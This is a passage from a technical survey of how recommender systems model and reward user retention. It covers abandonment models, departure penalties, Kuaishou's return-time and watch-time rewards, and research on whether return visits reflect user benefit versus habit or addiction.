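Ben-Porat and colleagues reduce the problem to a short list of candidate policies, each of which shows one category for a set number of rounds and then the other. For each new user, their algorithm runs the candidate whose average return so far, plus a margin for uncertainty, is highest. With two user types and two categories, regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}\ln T$, so the average loss per user shrinks towards zero. They left open how to learn with more categories, or with several types when a miss only sometimes causes a departure. Regret is measured against the policy with the most clicks, so a learner can have low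 regret and still lose nearly all users of one type.

### How much to ask of each user

In some services the platform chooses an amount, such as how many newsletters to send. In *Learning with Abandonment*, Schmit and Johari (2018) model each user as having a hidden tolerance $\theta$, drawn from a known distribution $F$. At each step the platform chooses a level $x$. If $x$ is at most $\theta$, the platform earns $r(x)$ and the user stays. Otherwise, the user leaves forever.

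One might expect the platform to start low and raise the level until it learns how much each user will accept. Schmit and Johari prove that it should instead choose one level and keep it, namely the level that maximises

$$r(x)\,(1-F(x)).$$

Suppose a platform plans to send $y$ newsletters today and a larger number $z$ tomorrow. Users who cannot tolerate $y$ will leave today whether it sends $y$ or $z$. The platform has already judged $z$ worth the risk for everyone else, and waiting a day does not change their tolerance, so it may as well send $z$ today.

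If $r(x) = x$ and tolerances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best level is 0.5, and half of the users leave at once. An operator who knew each user's tolerance could keep everybody and earn twice as much. The discount factor does not affect the best level, because a more patient operator values the users it loses and the users it keeps more highly in the same proportion.

Patience does help when tolerance varies from day to day. If each user draws a fresh tolerance at every step, the best level maximises

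$$\frac{r(x)(1-F(x))}{1-\gamma(1-F(x))}.$$

With the same numbers it falls to 0.24 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and to 0.09 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Any user might leave at any step, so the operator protects all of them. With fixed tolerances, however, each user either leaves at the first step or never leaves. Hard-to-please users are closer to this fixed case because their standards tend to last, so a longer horizon alone may do little for them.

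Schmit and Johari then let users signal annoyance without leaving, for example by ignoring a notification. When the level exceeds a user's tolerance, the operator earns nothing for that step, but the user stays with probability $q$. The best policy now adapts to the individual. It raises and lowers the level to find the user's tolerance, and stops searching once learning more is not worth the risk. It starts above 0.5 when users rarely leave after a bad experience, and below 0.5 when they usually leave and the operator is patient enough.

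An operator must also learn the distribution $F$, and doing so drives some users away. In simulations with 2,000 users, the best of three methods began by measuring the exact tolerances of 110 of them. In practice, that would mean raising the level in small steps until each of the 110 left.

### Learning from users who may not stay

Departures reduce the data a recommender can learn from. *Optimizing recommendations under abandonment risks* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) models each user with a patience score that rises by one after a good experience and falls by one after a bad one. The user may also leave for good at any score. Suppose a newsletter can carry one, two or three advertisements, and a user with a patience score of 1 leaves with probability 0.9 after seeing three. The operator can expect to observe that combination at most $1/0.9$, or about 1.1, times, which is too few for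 a reliable estimate.

Their solution is to use data from earlier users. The operator starts with the action least likely to make anyone leave, such as sending a newsletter with valuable coupons, and records how the new user responds. It then finds earlier users who responded similarly and plans from estimates based on their pooled histories. This assumes that people who react alike to the first action also react alike later. A hard-to-please user may be as happy with a coupon as anyone else, and then the pooled histories will come mostly from users who are easier to please.

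Bastani, Harsha and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Personalized Product Recommendations with Customer Disengagement*, looked for the effect of poor recommendations in an airline's email campaigns. In each of seven campaigns over a year, the airline recommended the same destinations to all 130,510 customers in the sample. The researchers used clicks from the first five to predict how relevant the sixth and seventh were to each customer. Customers were more likely to click in the seventh if the sixth had been relevant to them, even after the researchers controlled for the relevance of the seventh. They call the result suggestive because the data are observational. Ignoring an email is also a milder reaction than leaving a service.

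In one model, each customer has a minimum standard, and a recommendation below it makes the customer leave with some fixed probability. Provably, no policy can keep every customer, because it must make its first recommendations before it has any data on what the customer likes. Standard bandit algorithms can do much worse. For some catalogues, an algorithm cannot learn a customer's tastes without showing products below that customer's standard. Standard algorithms keep trying such products, so every customer eventually leaves.

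Bastani and colleagues respond by letting the bandit explore only a set of similar products that most customers would tolerate. The operator selects this set before a new customer arrives. In simulations with ten products, the restriction doubled the average time customers stayed when a poor recommendation had a 50% chance of driving them away, and quadrupled it when the chance was 100%. When the chance was 1%, the restriction made little difference.

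The method disadvantages customers with unusual tastes, whose preferred products may not be in the set. The authors accept this openly, arguing that such customers are unlikely to turn up and that catering to them puts mainstream customers at risk. But the method typically estimates newcomers' tastes from existing customers. On the invented platform under Policy A, that estimate would put hard-to-please users at 7% of newcomers when they are half. An operator using this method would do better to estimate tastes from everyone who arrived, including those who left after a single visit.

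The case for strict limits is weaker when people lose interest only temporarily. The proof that no policy can keep everyone no longer holds if disengaged customers return soon enough, although limiting exploration still helped in experiments. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues, 2026) studies a health app whose patients never leave outright. Each patient has an engagement level that carries over from day to day, and both the app's requests and the patient's compliance can raise or lower it. The app can ask for less when engagement is low and more once it recovers. In simulations calibrated on a trial about sitting less at work, planning this way reduced worst-case losses to between a third and a half of the next-best method's. For some types of patient, simpler methods did just as well. The model assumes that the app can observe engagement directly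 through daily check-ins, which few recommenders have.

### Adding a fine

When a user leaves, the implicit penalty is the reward they would have brought in, which may be small for a hard-to-please user. A designer who thinks this penalty is too small can add an explicit one, but this is difficult because every user leaves eventually.

| Policy | Current users | Departures per week | Departure rate | Newcomers who leave in their first week |
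|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,080 | 80 | 7.4% | 27% |
| B | 1,400 | 80 | 5.7% | 7% |
| C | 2,500 | 80 | 3.2% | 5% |

In the steady state, departures equal arrivals, so each of the three policies loses 80 users a week. A fixed penalty per departure, however large, therefore reduces each policy's reward by the same amount and cannot change their ranking.

The designer can instead penalize the departure rate, which does differ between policies. Suppose the reward is average satisfaction minus a weight times the departure rate. Policy A scores highest if the weight is below about 5.2, Policy B if it is between 5.2 and 10.1, and Policy C if it is above that. On a real platform, the designer would not know which weights favor B. Because 80 users arrive each week under every policy, the departure rate is also 80 divided by the number of users, so weighting it heavily amounts to rewarding a large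 user base. The share of newcomers who leave in their first week separates A from B much more sharply, because it counts hard-to-please users in proportion to their share of arrivals.

A fine does have an effect while the user mix is changing, but the resulting loss occurs only once. When the platform switches from B to A, 240 users leave in the first week, 160 in the second and 120 in the third. The switch causes 320 extra departures in total before the weekly number returns to 80, while the increase in average satisfaction lasts. If the fine subtracts a tenth of a percentage point of average satisfaction for each departure, the higher satisfaction has made up for the extra fines by the eighth week. Doubling the fine delays this only to the eleventh.

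A better design scores every week after a user leaves as zero. The operator follows each newcomer for a fixed period, say 26 weeks, and counts the weeks in which that person was present and satisfied. The average newcomer spends 27% of the period satisfied under A, 34% under B and 26% under C. The operator does not have to guess how satisfied departed users would have been, but this design treats their time away from the service as worth nothing to them.

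A fine can also make newcomers unwelcome. For a user who stays $T$ weeks, the discounted fine is

$$-c\,\gamma^T = -c + c(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t.$$

A penalty of $c$ when a user leaves is equivalent to a penalty of $c$ when the user joins plus a reward of $c(1-\gamma)$ for each week the user stays. If $c$ equals the reward from 10 satisfied weeks, the weekly reward is worth 0.5 satisfied weeks at $\gamma = 0.95$ and 0.1 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Raising $\gamma$, which makes the learner more patient, therefore weakens its incentive to keep users but doesn't change the penalty when they join.

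At $\gamma = 0.95$ under Policy B, a hard-to-please newcomer adds 3.45 discounted satisfied weeks and an expected fine of 6.55. The total reward falls by 3.1 when such a person joins and rises by 4.8 when an easy-to-please person does. If the recommender also chooses what people see before they sign up, it can raise its reward by discouraging hard-to-please people from joining. Charging for the departure rate does not prevent this, because with only easy-to-please users, Policy A would have 85% satisfaction and a 4% departure rate, both better than A or B achieves with the full mix.

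The designer can remove the penalty for each user who joins and keep the weekly reward for each user who stays. Decisions about existing users don't change, since the system could no longer affect their joining penalty, and a newcomer can no longer reduce the total. The size of the weekly reward still matters, because the system receives it whether or not the user is satisfied. With a weekly reward of 0.5, B scores 10.8 per newcomer and C scores 10.4, but with a weekly reward of 1, B scores 15.4 and C scores 16.0.

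A fine also does not stop a recommender from sorting users after they join. In Schmit and Johari's fixed-tolerance example with $\gamma = 0.9$, a fine of 2 lowers the best level from 0.5 to 0.4, so 40% of users still leave at once. Reducing that share to 10% would require a fine of 8, which is more than the 5 that a user who accepted the original level forever would bring in.

Large fines also discourage the recommender from trying unfamiliar items on new users. Suppose an unfamiliar item has a 10% chance of revealing a taste that would add four discounted satisfied weeks, and a 10% chance of driving away a hard-to-please new user. Under Policy B at $\gamma = 0.95$, the expected gain is 0.40 and the expected loss is 0.34, so the item is worth trying. A fine of 10 raises the expected loss to 0.69, so the recommender will keep to familiar items. Hard-to-please users lose most from this, because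 familiar items already fail to satisfy them.

Some caution is reasonable, given Bastani and colleagues' findings on standard bandits. A designer can still let the system explore by exempting a small share of recommendations from the departure penalty, or by placing one unfamiliar item among several safe ones. Schmit and Johari's results also support giving users an easy way to reject an item without leaving, since the system can then explore with less risk of losing them.

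All of these penalties require the operator to know when someone has left. On a subscription service, a penalty for cancellations would also count subscriptions that end because a payment failed, and it would reward the system for making it harder to cancel. On a free app, a rule that treats users as gone after 30 days of inactivity, like the music platform's, delays the penalty by a month. Operators can measure the time until a user's next visit much sooner, which is one reason some, such as Kuaishou, train on it.

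## Rewarding return visits

Cai and colleagues built Kuaishou's system, an early large-scale recommender that trains on return time directly. They call it RLUR, for Reinforcement Learning for User Retention. If $T(s_i)$ is the return time after a user's session $i$, RLUR learns to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,i-1}\,T(s_i), \qquad \gamma = 0.95.$$

The goal is to minimize this number. A user who always comes back after the same gap $T$ has a total of $T/(1-0.95)$, or $20T$. Because the discount applies per session and not per day, the system's effective horizon is roughly 20 visits. That is four days for someone who opens the app five times a day, and 20 weeks for someone who opens it weekly.

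### What RLUR sees and controls

At each request, the policy receives the user's age, gender and location, statistics on past reactions, the videos and feedback from the last three requests, and data on the candidate videos. It then outputs an average and a spread for eight ranking weights, each between 0 and 4. The system draws the actual weights at random, so it keeps trying slightly different mixtures. The predictions being weighted include short views, long views, shares and visits to a creator's page. RLUR controls only these weights, so it does not learn which individual videos bring people back.

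Two models called critics guide the training by estimating the totals that will follow from a given state and action. The first estimates the total of future return times. Since a return time arrives only once per session, the researchers added a second critic for faster signals. Its total combines watch time in seconds, the number of likes, follows, comments and shares, and a bonus for user histories that the model has rarely seen, which encourages exploration. The policy minimises the first critic's estimate minus the second's, with a weight of 1 on each.

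Return times depend on a lot besides the recommendations, so RLUR divides each one by a prediction and caps the result at 3:

$$r = \min\left(\frac{T(s_i)}{(1-p)\,T_{60}},\; 3\right).$$

Here $T_{60}$ is the 60th percentile of all return times, and $p$ is the predicted chance that this user returns sooner. The denominator is a low estimate of the user's expected return time, because a user who stays away for at least $T_{60}$ with probability $1-p$ has an average return time of at least $(1-p)\,T_{60}$.

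Suppose $T_{60}$ is 20 hours. A user with a 60% chance of returning within that time has a predicted gap of 8 hours, so the penalty is 1 for a return after 8 hours, 2 after 16 hours, and 3 after 24 hours or longer. The cap prevents a single long absence from dominating training, but it also makes long absences indistinguishable. The predicted gap can never exceed $T_{60}$, so every user gets a penalty of 3 for any gap above 60 hours. Someone who opens the app once a week gets a penalty of 3 per visit, and would still get 3 if better recommendations brought them back every three days.

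### Results in the simulator and in the app

In the simulator built from public Kuaishou logs, the researchers compared RLUR with the cross-entropy method (CEM), which searches for good ranking weights by trial and error, and TD3, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

| Method | Average return time (days) | Next-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| CEM | 2.036 | 58.7% |
| TD3 | 2.009 | 59.2% |
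| Return time only, $\gamma = 0$ | 2.001 | 59.6% |
| Return time only, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 1.961 | 60.1% |
| Full RLUR | 1.892 | 61.8% |

Adding the remaining techniques to the version with $\gamma = 0.9$ shortened the average return time by 0.069 days. The researchers did not test those techniques separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

They then randomly assigned Kuaishou's users to RLUR or CEM. After 100 days, RLUR's users opened the app 0.450% more often. Daily active users were up 0.2%, next-day retention 0.053% and seven-day retention 0.063%. The gains grew slowly until about day 80 and then rose sharply until day 100, but the authors do not explain why.

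The retention figure is about four or five extra returning users per 10,000, but on a platform this large, Cai and colleagues consider a change of 0.01% in retention or 0.1% in daily active users statistically significant. With 400 million daily users, an increase of 0.2% is 800,000 people.

App opens rose more than twice as much as daily active users, so some of the extra opens came from people who were already active that day. A reward for shorter return times also rewards those opens. If someone who visits once a day starts visiting twice, an hour apart, their average gap falls from about 24 hours to about 12, even if they watch no more than before.

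Outside events move these numbers far more than any ranking change does. In *AURO*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2023) found that the chance of a user returning the next day was about 70% in one week and about 81% in the next. A before-and-after comparison could not have detected RLUR's effect, so the random split matters. Xue and colleagues kept return time as the reward at the end of each session, but added a component to the policy that responds to shifts in the policy's estimated performance. Their system also discards exploratory actions with low estimated value before users see the results.

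### Users who never return

A user who leaves for good has no next session, so $T(s_i)$ never gets a value. Cai and colleagues do not say how they score such users, and their simulator does not show how either, because its return model covers only the ten days after each session. The argument below is an inference from the published formula, and Kuaishou's engineers may well have handled these users in a way they did not describe.

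The simplest choice is to treat a departure as a very long gap. The cap turns it into a cost of 3, and nothing follows. A user who stays and returns about when predicted costs roughly 1 per visit, for a total of

$$1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.95} = 20.$$

Minimising this number would favour a user who leaves, at 3, over a loyal one, at 20, because each visit adds a penalty and leaving stops the penalties. If each visit earned a positive reward instead, the system would lose future rewards when a user left.

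In reinforcement learning, many algorithms wrongly give final states a value of zero, which can bias them towards ending an episode early or towards continuing, depending on the sign of the rewards they have learned. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for learning algorithms, includes a small test environment where the agent can continue until time runs out or move to a state that ends the episode. Each step earns a point in one version and loses a point in the other. An algorithm biased towards ending early does well when steps lose points and badly when they earn them. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) describes the same bias more generally: when all rewards are negative, a value of zero after the end makes ending look better than it should.

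Leaving out sessions with no return does not solve the problem, because the system would then learn only from people who came back. This creates another composition effect. If a bad recommendation drove away someone who would otherwise have returned late, a long return time would disappear from the data and the average would improve.

A proper terminal cost charges the system for the visits that the departed user will never make. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) explains the standard device, an absorbing state that the agent enters at the end and never leaves. The total for the final step then includes the discounted sum of everything that accrues there. If the departure costs $k$ and so does every later step in the absorbing state, the total is

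$$k + \gamma k + \gamma^2 k + \dots = \frac{k}{1-\gamma}.$$

If each missed visit carries a penalty of 3, a departure carries a total penalty of $3/(1-0.95) = 60$. No visit can carry a penalty above 3, so the total penalty for a user who stays can't exceed 60, and losing a user never increases the system's total reward.

To see the effect on the invented platform, let each user who stays cost 1 a week and each departure cost $c$. If a fraction $d$ leave each week, a newcomer's expected total is

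$$\frac{(1-d) + d\,c}{1-\gamma(1-d)}.$$

The table gives the average over easy-to-please and hard-to-please newcomers.

| Policy | Departure costs 3 | Departure costs 20 | Departure costs 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.0 | 20.0 | 48.1 |
| B | 10.3 | 20.0 | 42.9 |
| C | 12.1 | 20.0 | 38.5 |

With a terminal cost of 3, the system chooses Policy A, which loses half of its hard-to-please users every week. With a terminal cost of 20, leaving and staying carry the same penalty, so all three policies tie. With a terminal cost of 60, Policy C ranks first and Policy A ranks last. Policy C ranks above Policy B because it keeps people longer, although it satisfies fewer of them. No choice of terminal cost can correct for that.

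RLUR's second critic may offset the problem. It also adds up rewards over future sessions, so when a user leaves, the system loses the reward from the watch time and likes that user would have provided. In the example of the loyal user, a departure avoids 17 in return-time penalties, and an immediate reward of only about 0.9 per later visit would cancel that gain. Since the immediate reward counts watch time in seconds, almost any visit would provide enough, unless the engineers rescale it. But the incentive to prevent departures would then come from watch time, so it would be weakest for users who watch little.

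Designers can also avoid deciding when a user has left by giving the system a penalty of 1 for each day the user does not open the app, and discounting by day. A user who has left then adds the maximum penalty every day. Up to a constant, this is the same as rewarding each day the user is active. Extra visits within a day earn no reward, so the system has no incentive to split one visit into two.

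### Separate policies by activity level

A person who opens the app five times a day produces 35 sessions a week, while a weekly visitor produces one. A policy trained on sessions would therefore learn mostly from heavy users, who return quickly whatever the system shows them. To address this, Cai and colleagues trained separate policies for highly active and less active users, but they do not report results for each group separately.

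Pinterest's experience shows the risk of applying one rule to all users. Wang and colleagues wanted to penalise recommendations that users open and abandon almost at once, and they first counted any view shorter than one second that led to no further action, such as a save. Overall home feed figures improved, but over a longer period, retention and engagement declined among less active users. The team then found that the chance of a later action rises sharply at about one second for the most active users and at about half a second for everyone else, so the first version had probably penalised some items that less active users found worthwhile. They lowered the threshold to half a second for those users, and in a month-long experiment the trends in daily and weekly active users stayed positive for both groups.

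Splitting users by activity creates a measurement problem because people move between the groups. Suppose three highly active users return after 4, 6 and 8 hours, and two less active users return after 30 and 50. The third user becomes dissatisfied and starts returning after 14 hours, so the operator moves that user to the less active group. The first group's average gap falls from 6 hours to 5, and the second group's falls from 40 to about 31. Both averages improve although nobody comes back sooner. The operator can prevent this by grouping users by their activity before the new policy starts and keeping those groups fixed throughout the comparison.

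### Spreading one return over a session

A user may see dozens of videos in a session, but the session produces only one return time. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks*, designed a method for spreading that signal back over the session. A generative flow network treats the possible sessions as channels that branch and rejoin, with probability flowing through them like water. The amount that flows out at the end of a session has to match its retention reward $\mathcal{R}$. At every earlier step the flow has to balance:

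$$F(s_t)\,P_F(s_{t+1}\mid s_t) = F(s_{t+1})\,P_B(s_t\mid s_{t+1}).$$

$F(s_t)$ is the flow through state $s_t$, and $P_F$ is the probability that the policy moves the user from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$. $P_B$ estimates the probability that a user now in $s_{t+1}$ came from $s_t$. Training reduces the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides. The reward fixes the flow at the last state, which constrains the flow at the state before it, and so on back to the start of the session. A request receives credit if it moves the user into a state from which sessions tend to end in quick returns.

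In the simplest case, a session has one request and the policy can show list X or list Y. Users return one day after seeing X and two days after seeing Y. In the live system, the retention reward is the reciprocal of the number of days before the user returns, which gives 1 for X and 0.5 for Y. The total flow is 1.5, so the policy learns to show X two-thirds of the time and Y one-third. An ordinary reinforcement learner would eventually show only X. The flow-based policy keeps collecting data on Y, but some users return later as a result.

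A good return can hide a bad list, since a user may come back because of one excellent list among several poor ones. Liu and colleagues therefore combine the retention reward with the immediate rewards $r_t$, such as clicks and watch time:

$$R(\text{session}) = \mathcal{R}\cdot e^{\alpha\sum_t r_t}.$$

The immediate reward $r_t$ at each step multiplies the right-hand side of the balance equation by $e^{\alpha r_t}$. With $\alpha = 1$, an immediate reward of 0.69 for list Y doubles its flow from 0.5 to 1, and the policy shows X and Y equally often. By choosing $\alpha$, the designer sets how much immediate feedback makes up for a user returning later.

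The method credits whole requests, so all the videos in one list share the credit. The credit also reflects association, not cause. If devoted users who would have come back anyway watch a certain kind of video, it still gets credit for their return.

In a simulator based on Kuaishou data, the flow-based method had an average return time of 1.496 days, compared with 1.786 for RLUR and 2.382 for TD3. Training it on the retention reward alone raised the return time by 4.7% and lowered the click rate by 45%. Summing the immediate rewards and applying them only at the end of the session did little better. These results support Cai and colleagues' decision to add immediate rewards, even if a designer cares only about retention.

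The gains in live tests were much smaller. Liu and colleagues tried the method in two ranking stages of a video platform, with 10% of traffic in each test. In the first stage, next-day retention rose by 0.015% overall and by 0.069% among less active users. In the second stage, where the baseline was already a reinforcement learner, the overall change of 0.002% was not statistically significant, but retention among less active users still rose by 0.056%. Watch time rose by 0.558% in the first stage and 0.224% in the second. The method had the most effect on retention among less active users, who have more room to return sooner.

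With the reciprocal, a departure also gets a lower reward than any return. A return after 30 days gets 1/30, while a user who never comes back gets close to zero. However, the reward covers only one session. Losing a user who would have come back in two days reduces the reward by 0.5, no matter how many visits would have followed.

### The move to watch time

Kuaishou has since built a recommender that generates its picks directly, much as a language model generates text. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward for it based on watch time. The team chose watch time because every video produces some, and because it correlates closely with the two measures Kuaishou cares about most. These are the time users spend in the app and LT7 (seven-day lifetime), which tracks users' activity over the following week. *PIT* (2026), a later Kuaishou paper, treats OneRec-V2 as the current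 production system and gives priority to the same two measures.

Raw watch time favours long videos, so OneRec-V2 compares each viewing with the same user's history of watching videos of similar length. If a user watches 40 seconds of a one-minute video, and that is at least as long as 90% of the viewings in that history, the viewing scores 0.9. In each training batch, viewings in the top quarter of scores count as +1, videos the user explicitly disliked count as −1, and the system ignores the rest.

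This reward compares users with themselves, so people who watch for hours do not dominate it as they would with raw minutes. But about a quarter of a dissatisfied user's viewings will also count as successes, even if the user found all of them mediocre. The reward also does not directly penalize departures, because a user who has left produces no more viewings.

In a one-week test on 5% of traffic, OneRec-V2 raised time in the app by 0.467% and LT7 by 0.069% compared with the previous version. On Kuaishou Lite, a second version of the app, time rose more, by 0.741%, but LT7 rose less, by 0.034%, so the two are less closely linked than the choice of reward implies. OneRec-V2 also had a new architecture, which may explain part of both gains. A separate test compared the watch-time reward with a learned reward that combined several objectives. The watch-time reward increased time in the app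 slightly more, but it raised comments by only 0.9%, compared with 15.5% for the learned reward. The results of that test did not include LT7, so it is still unclear whether the new reward itself improves retention.

The team acknowledges that it relies on rules linking short-term to long-term results and would prefer the model to optimise long-term value directly. It also found that views of cold-start videos, which have little or no viewing history, fell by 44.7% on the main app when OneRec-V2 handled all requests in a test group. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) addresses this drop on Kwai, the company's app in Brazil, by adding separate components for watch time, sharing and cold-start videos, each with a fixed quota of candidates. Cold-start results improved by 2.09%, and the number of users retained after seven days rose by 0.19%.

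Other changes to Kuaishou's recommender have raised retention. *SWIM* (2026) replaced the model that chooses among about 70 candidate lists for each request, and *ConAlign* (2026) corrected for biased training data that hid some user interests.

| Work | Main change | Change in retention |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Return-time reward | Next-day +0.053%, seven-day +0.063% |
| Liu and colleagues, first stage | Flow-based retention reward | Next-day +0.015% |
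| *OneRec-V2 Technical Report*, main app | Watch-time reward, new architecture | LT7 +0.069% |
| *SWIM* | New model for choosing lists | LT7 +0.048% |
| *ConAlign* | Correction for biased data | LT7 +0.029% |

The tests used different measures, baselines and durations, so the methods cannot be ranked from the table. Still, nothing in it suggests that directly rewarding returns raises retention more than improving the recommendations in other ways. All the gains are small, and *ConAlign* notes that most changes to a mature system have a negligible or negative effect on long-term engagement.

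Netflix uses return visits less directly, because long-term measures are noisy and delayed. It trains *GenRec* (2026), a ranker based on a language model, with extra weight on the kinds of viewing that past data link to members coming back. Netflix's engineers find this easier to deploy and maintain than full reinforcement learning.

*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), from Pinterest, ranks search results partly by the chance that a user will save an item and later come back to look at it. Counting only these returns makes credit assignment easier because each can be traced to the recommendation of a particular item, but the method misses users who return for any other reason.

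## When users come back without being better off

On the invented platform, Policy C has the best retention, although it satisfies a smaller share of each type of user than Policy B. In steady state, 96.8% of users stay from one week to the next under C, compared with 94.3% under B. An operator who judged service by retention would therefore choose C.

The example assumes this result, so it shows only that retention can fail to reflect satisfaction. On real services, people may return out of habit, because leaving is hard, because their friends are there, or because their tastes have shifted towards what the service offers.

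### What a return visit reveals

The usual argument for rewarding returns is that people may scroll longer than they meant to, but decide more calmly whether to open the app again. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a model around this difference. They compare a platform that maximises viewing to a party host who keeps refilling a bowl of potato chips because the guests keep eating, even though some guests may be hoping the host will take the bowl away.

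Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a deliberate self. After each item, the impulsive self moves straight on to the next with probability $p$, which the authors call the content's moreishness. Otherwise the deliberate self decides. It gets an average value of $\bar v$ from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability $q$. Every item also costs the user $W$, the value of the outside option, which is what the user would get from the best alternative use of the time. The expected net benefit $S$ of a session and its expected length $T$ are

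$$S = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The first term in each formula covers the items the user wants. The second covers those the user goes on watching after having had enough. The deliberate self decides whether to visit at all, and does so only if $S$ is not negative. With $\bar v = 2$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.9$, the formulas give these results:

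| Moreishness $p$ | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Sessions are longest at the point where the user gains nothing from visiting. Just past that point, the user stops visiting altogether, or goes "cold turkey". Retention can't be used to detect the falling value of visits before then, because the user comes back every time, whether a visit is worth 10 or 1 to them.

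Retention is more informative across many users than for one, because those with the best alternatives stop visiting first. In one of Kleinberg and colleagues' examples, the values of users' outside options are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, and more moreish content is somewhat more valuable. Their formulas imply that when $p = 0$, everyone visits and watches 2 items on average. At $p = 0.5$, 80% visit and watch an average of 3 items, and at $p = 0.8$, 4% visit and watch an average of 6. An operator who counted users would see a problem that one who tracked only session length would miss.

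Long sessions can also be a bad sign even when users have perfect self-control. Suppose a recommender replaces short, clear tutorials with long series that take longer to get to the point, so that $q$ rises from 0.9 to 0.95 and $\bar v$ falls from 2 to 1.4. With $p = 0$, sessions double to 20 items but the net benefit falls from 10 to 8, and the user still returns every time. However, Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising session length serves users almost as well as possible when no content is very moreish and all of it has similar value.

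### Separating useful visits from impulsive ones

In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta (2024) make the most developed case for learning from return visits. They accept that people sometimes open an app on impulse, but argue that the effect of an impulse fades quickly, while a useful session keeps bringing a person back for longer. The timing of visits should then show which sessions were useful.

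They model visits as a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. A user's rate of visits at time $t$ is

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t' < t}\left(\alpha_1\beta_1 e^{-\beta_1(t-t')} + \alpha_2\beta_2 e^{-\beta_2(t-t')}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the user's basic rate and the sum runs over past visits. On average, a session directly triggers $\alpha_1$ extra visits through impulse and $\alpha_2$ through usefulness. The rates $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how fast each effect fades, and the model assumes that $\beta_1$ is larger.

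Suppose $\beta_1 = 4$ and $\beta_2 = 1$, as in most of their experiments. An impulsive session has $\alpha_1 = 0.4$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.1$, while a useful one has $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.4$. Each triggers half an extra visit on average, so a simple count of returns does not distinguish them. However, the impulsive session produces 0.39 visits in the first half unit of time and 0.11 after that, while the useful one produces 0.24 and then 0.26. A reward for short return times, such as Kuaishou's, would favour the impulsive session.

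Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data on visit times will identify both effects if they fade at different speeds. The proof also assumes that recommendations don't depend on when the user visited before, which is probably untrue of a recommender that reacts to recent activity. In simulations, ranking items by estimated usefulness achieved the highest possible score. Ranking by both usefulness and moreishness lost almost half of that score when the two conflicted even slightly.

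These experiments used only synthetic data generated from the same model. When both effects faded at the same speed, the method could not separate them. The test of different fading speeds used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each for one simulated user. Someone who opens an app five times a day would take about 560 years to produce that much data. The researchers suggest pooling data from similar users, which would help if those users respond alike.

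The researchers cite evidence that usefulness and long-term retention go together. They expect whether users return to be a better guide than clicks or watch time, even if their model is only roughly right. This is plausible when impulses fade quickly. But the model leaves out long-term addiction, in which people may keep coming back regardless of their experience. The researchers warn that an operator could raise daily active users by making each session leave people craving another.

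### Habit and self-control

In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe their 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults on how long app habits last. Participants installed an app that measured their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. This group used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a reduction of 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, the group was still using the apps for 12 minutes a day less.

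About a fifth of the effect therefore lasted for six weeks without any payment. If using an app less now reduces later use, using it more now should increase later use, even if the content doesn't improve. Such a slow-fading habit could look like usefulness under Agarwal and colleagues' method. Habit is not harmful in itself, since people may also return to a service because they have learned to get more out of it.

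To measure self-control separately, the economists offered some participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. The tool was optional, and 89% used it. Their time on the apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. They were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks, even though it only restricted their use. Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to both results and estimated that, without self-control problems, participants would have spent 48 fewer minutes a day on these apps, or 31% less. The estimated reduction was under 10 minutes for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%.

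Allcott and colleagues' first paper on the experiment, *Digital Addiction* (2022), reports that people pay little attention to how habits form and only partly recognise their self-control problems. These errors weaken the link between returning and benefiting in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, where users correctly estimate the value of a visit. In the numerical example above, a user who believes $p$ is 0.9 expects a net benefit of 1 and visits. If $p$ is really 0.95, the session lasts 29 items on average and leaves the user worse off by 9. The user may make this mistake repeatedly, and each visit will count towards retention.

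The experiment measured minutes of use and did not test a recommender or a retention reward. Participants came through Facebook advertisements, early in the pandemic and before short videos became as common as they are now. The researchers also guided participants through setting their limits, so a limit that users had to find in a settings menu would probably do less. Overuse does not imply that people would be better off without the apps. The estimated loss from self-control problems was $4.62 per person over three weeks, while other estimates put a single platform's benefit to American users at $50 billion a year or more.

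In March 2026, Meta and Google were found liable in the American case *K.G.M. v. Meta* for deliberately designing addictive social media platforms. This finding about design does not by itself show what the companies trained their recommenders to increase.

### Obstacles to leaving

A person with no habit and perfect self-control may still stay because leaving is hard. In Kleinberg and colleagues' formulas, this difficulty lowers $W$, the value of the alternative. For example, a rival service is worth less to someone who cannot take their playlists or message history there. With $\bar v = 2$ and $p = q = 0.9$, lowering $W$ from 1 to 0.5 raises the net benefit of a visit from 1 to 10.5. The whole increase comes from the worse alternative, since the user watches the same 19 items and enjoys them no more than before.

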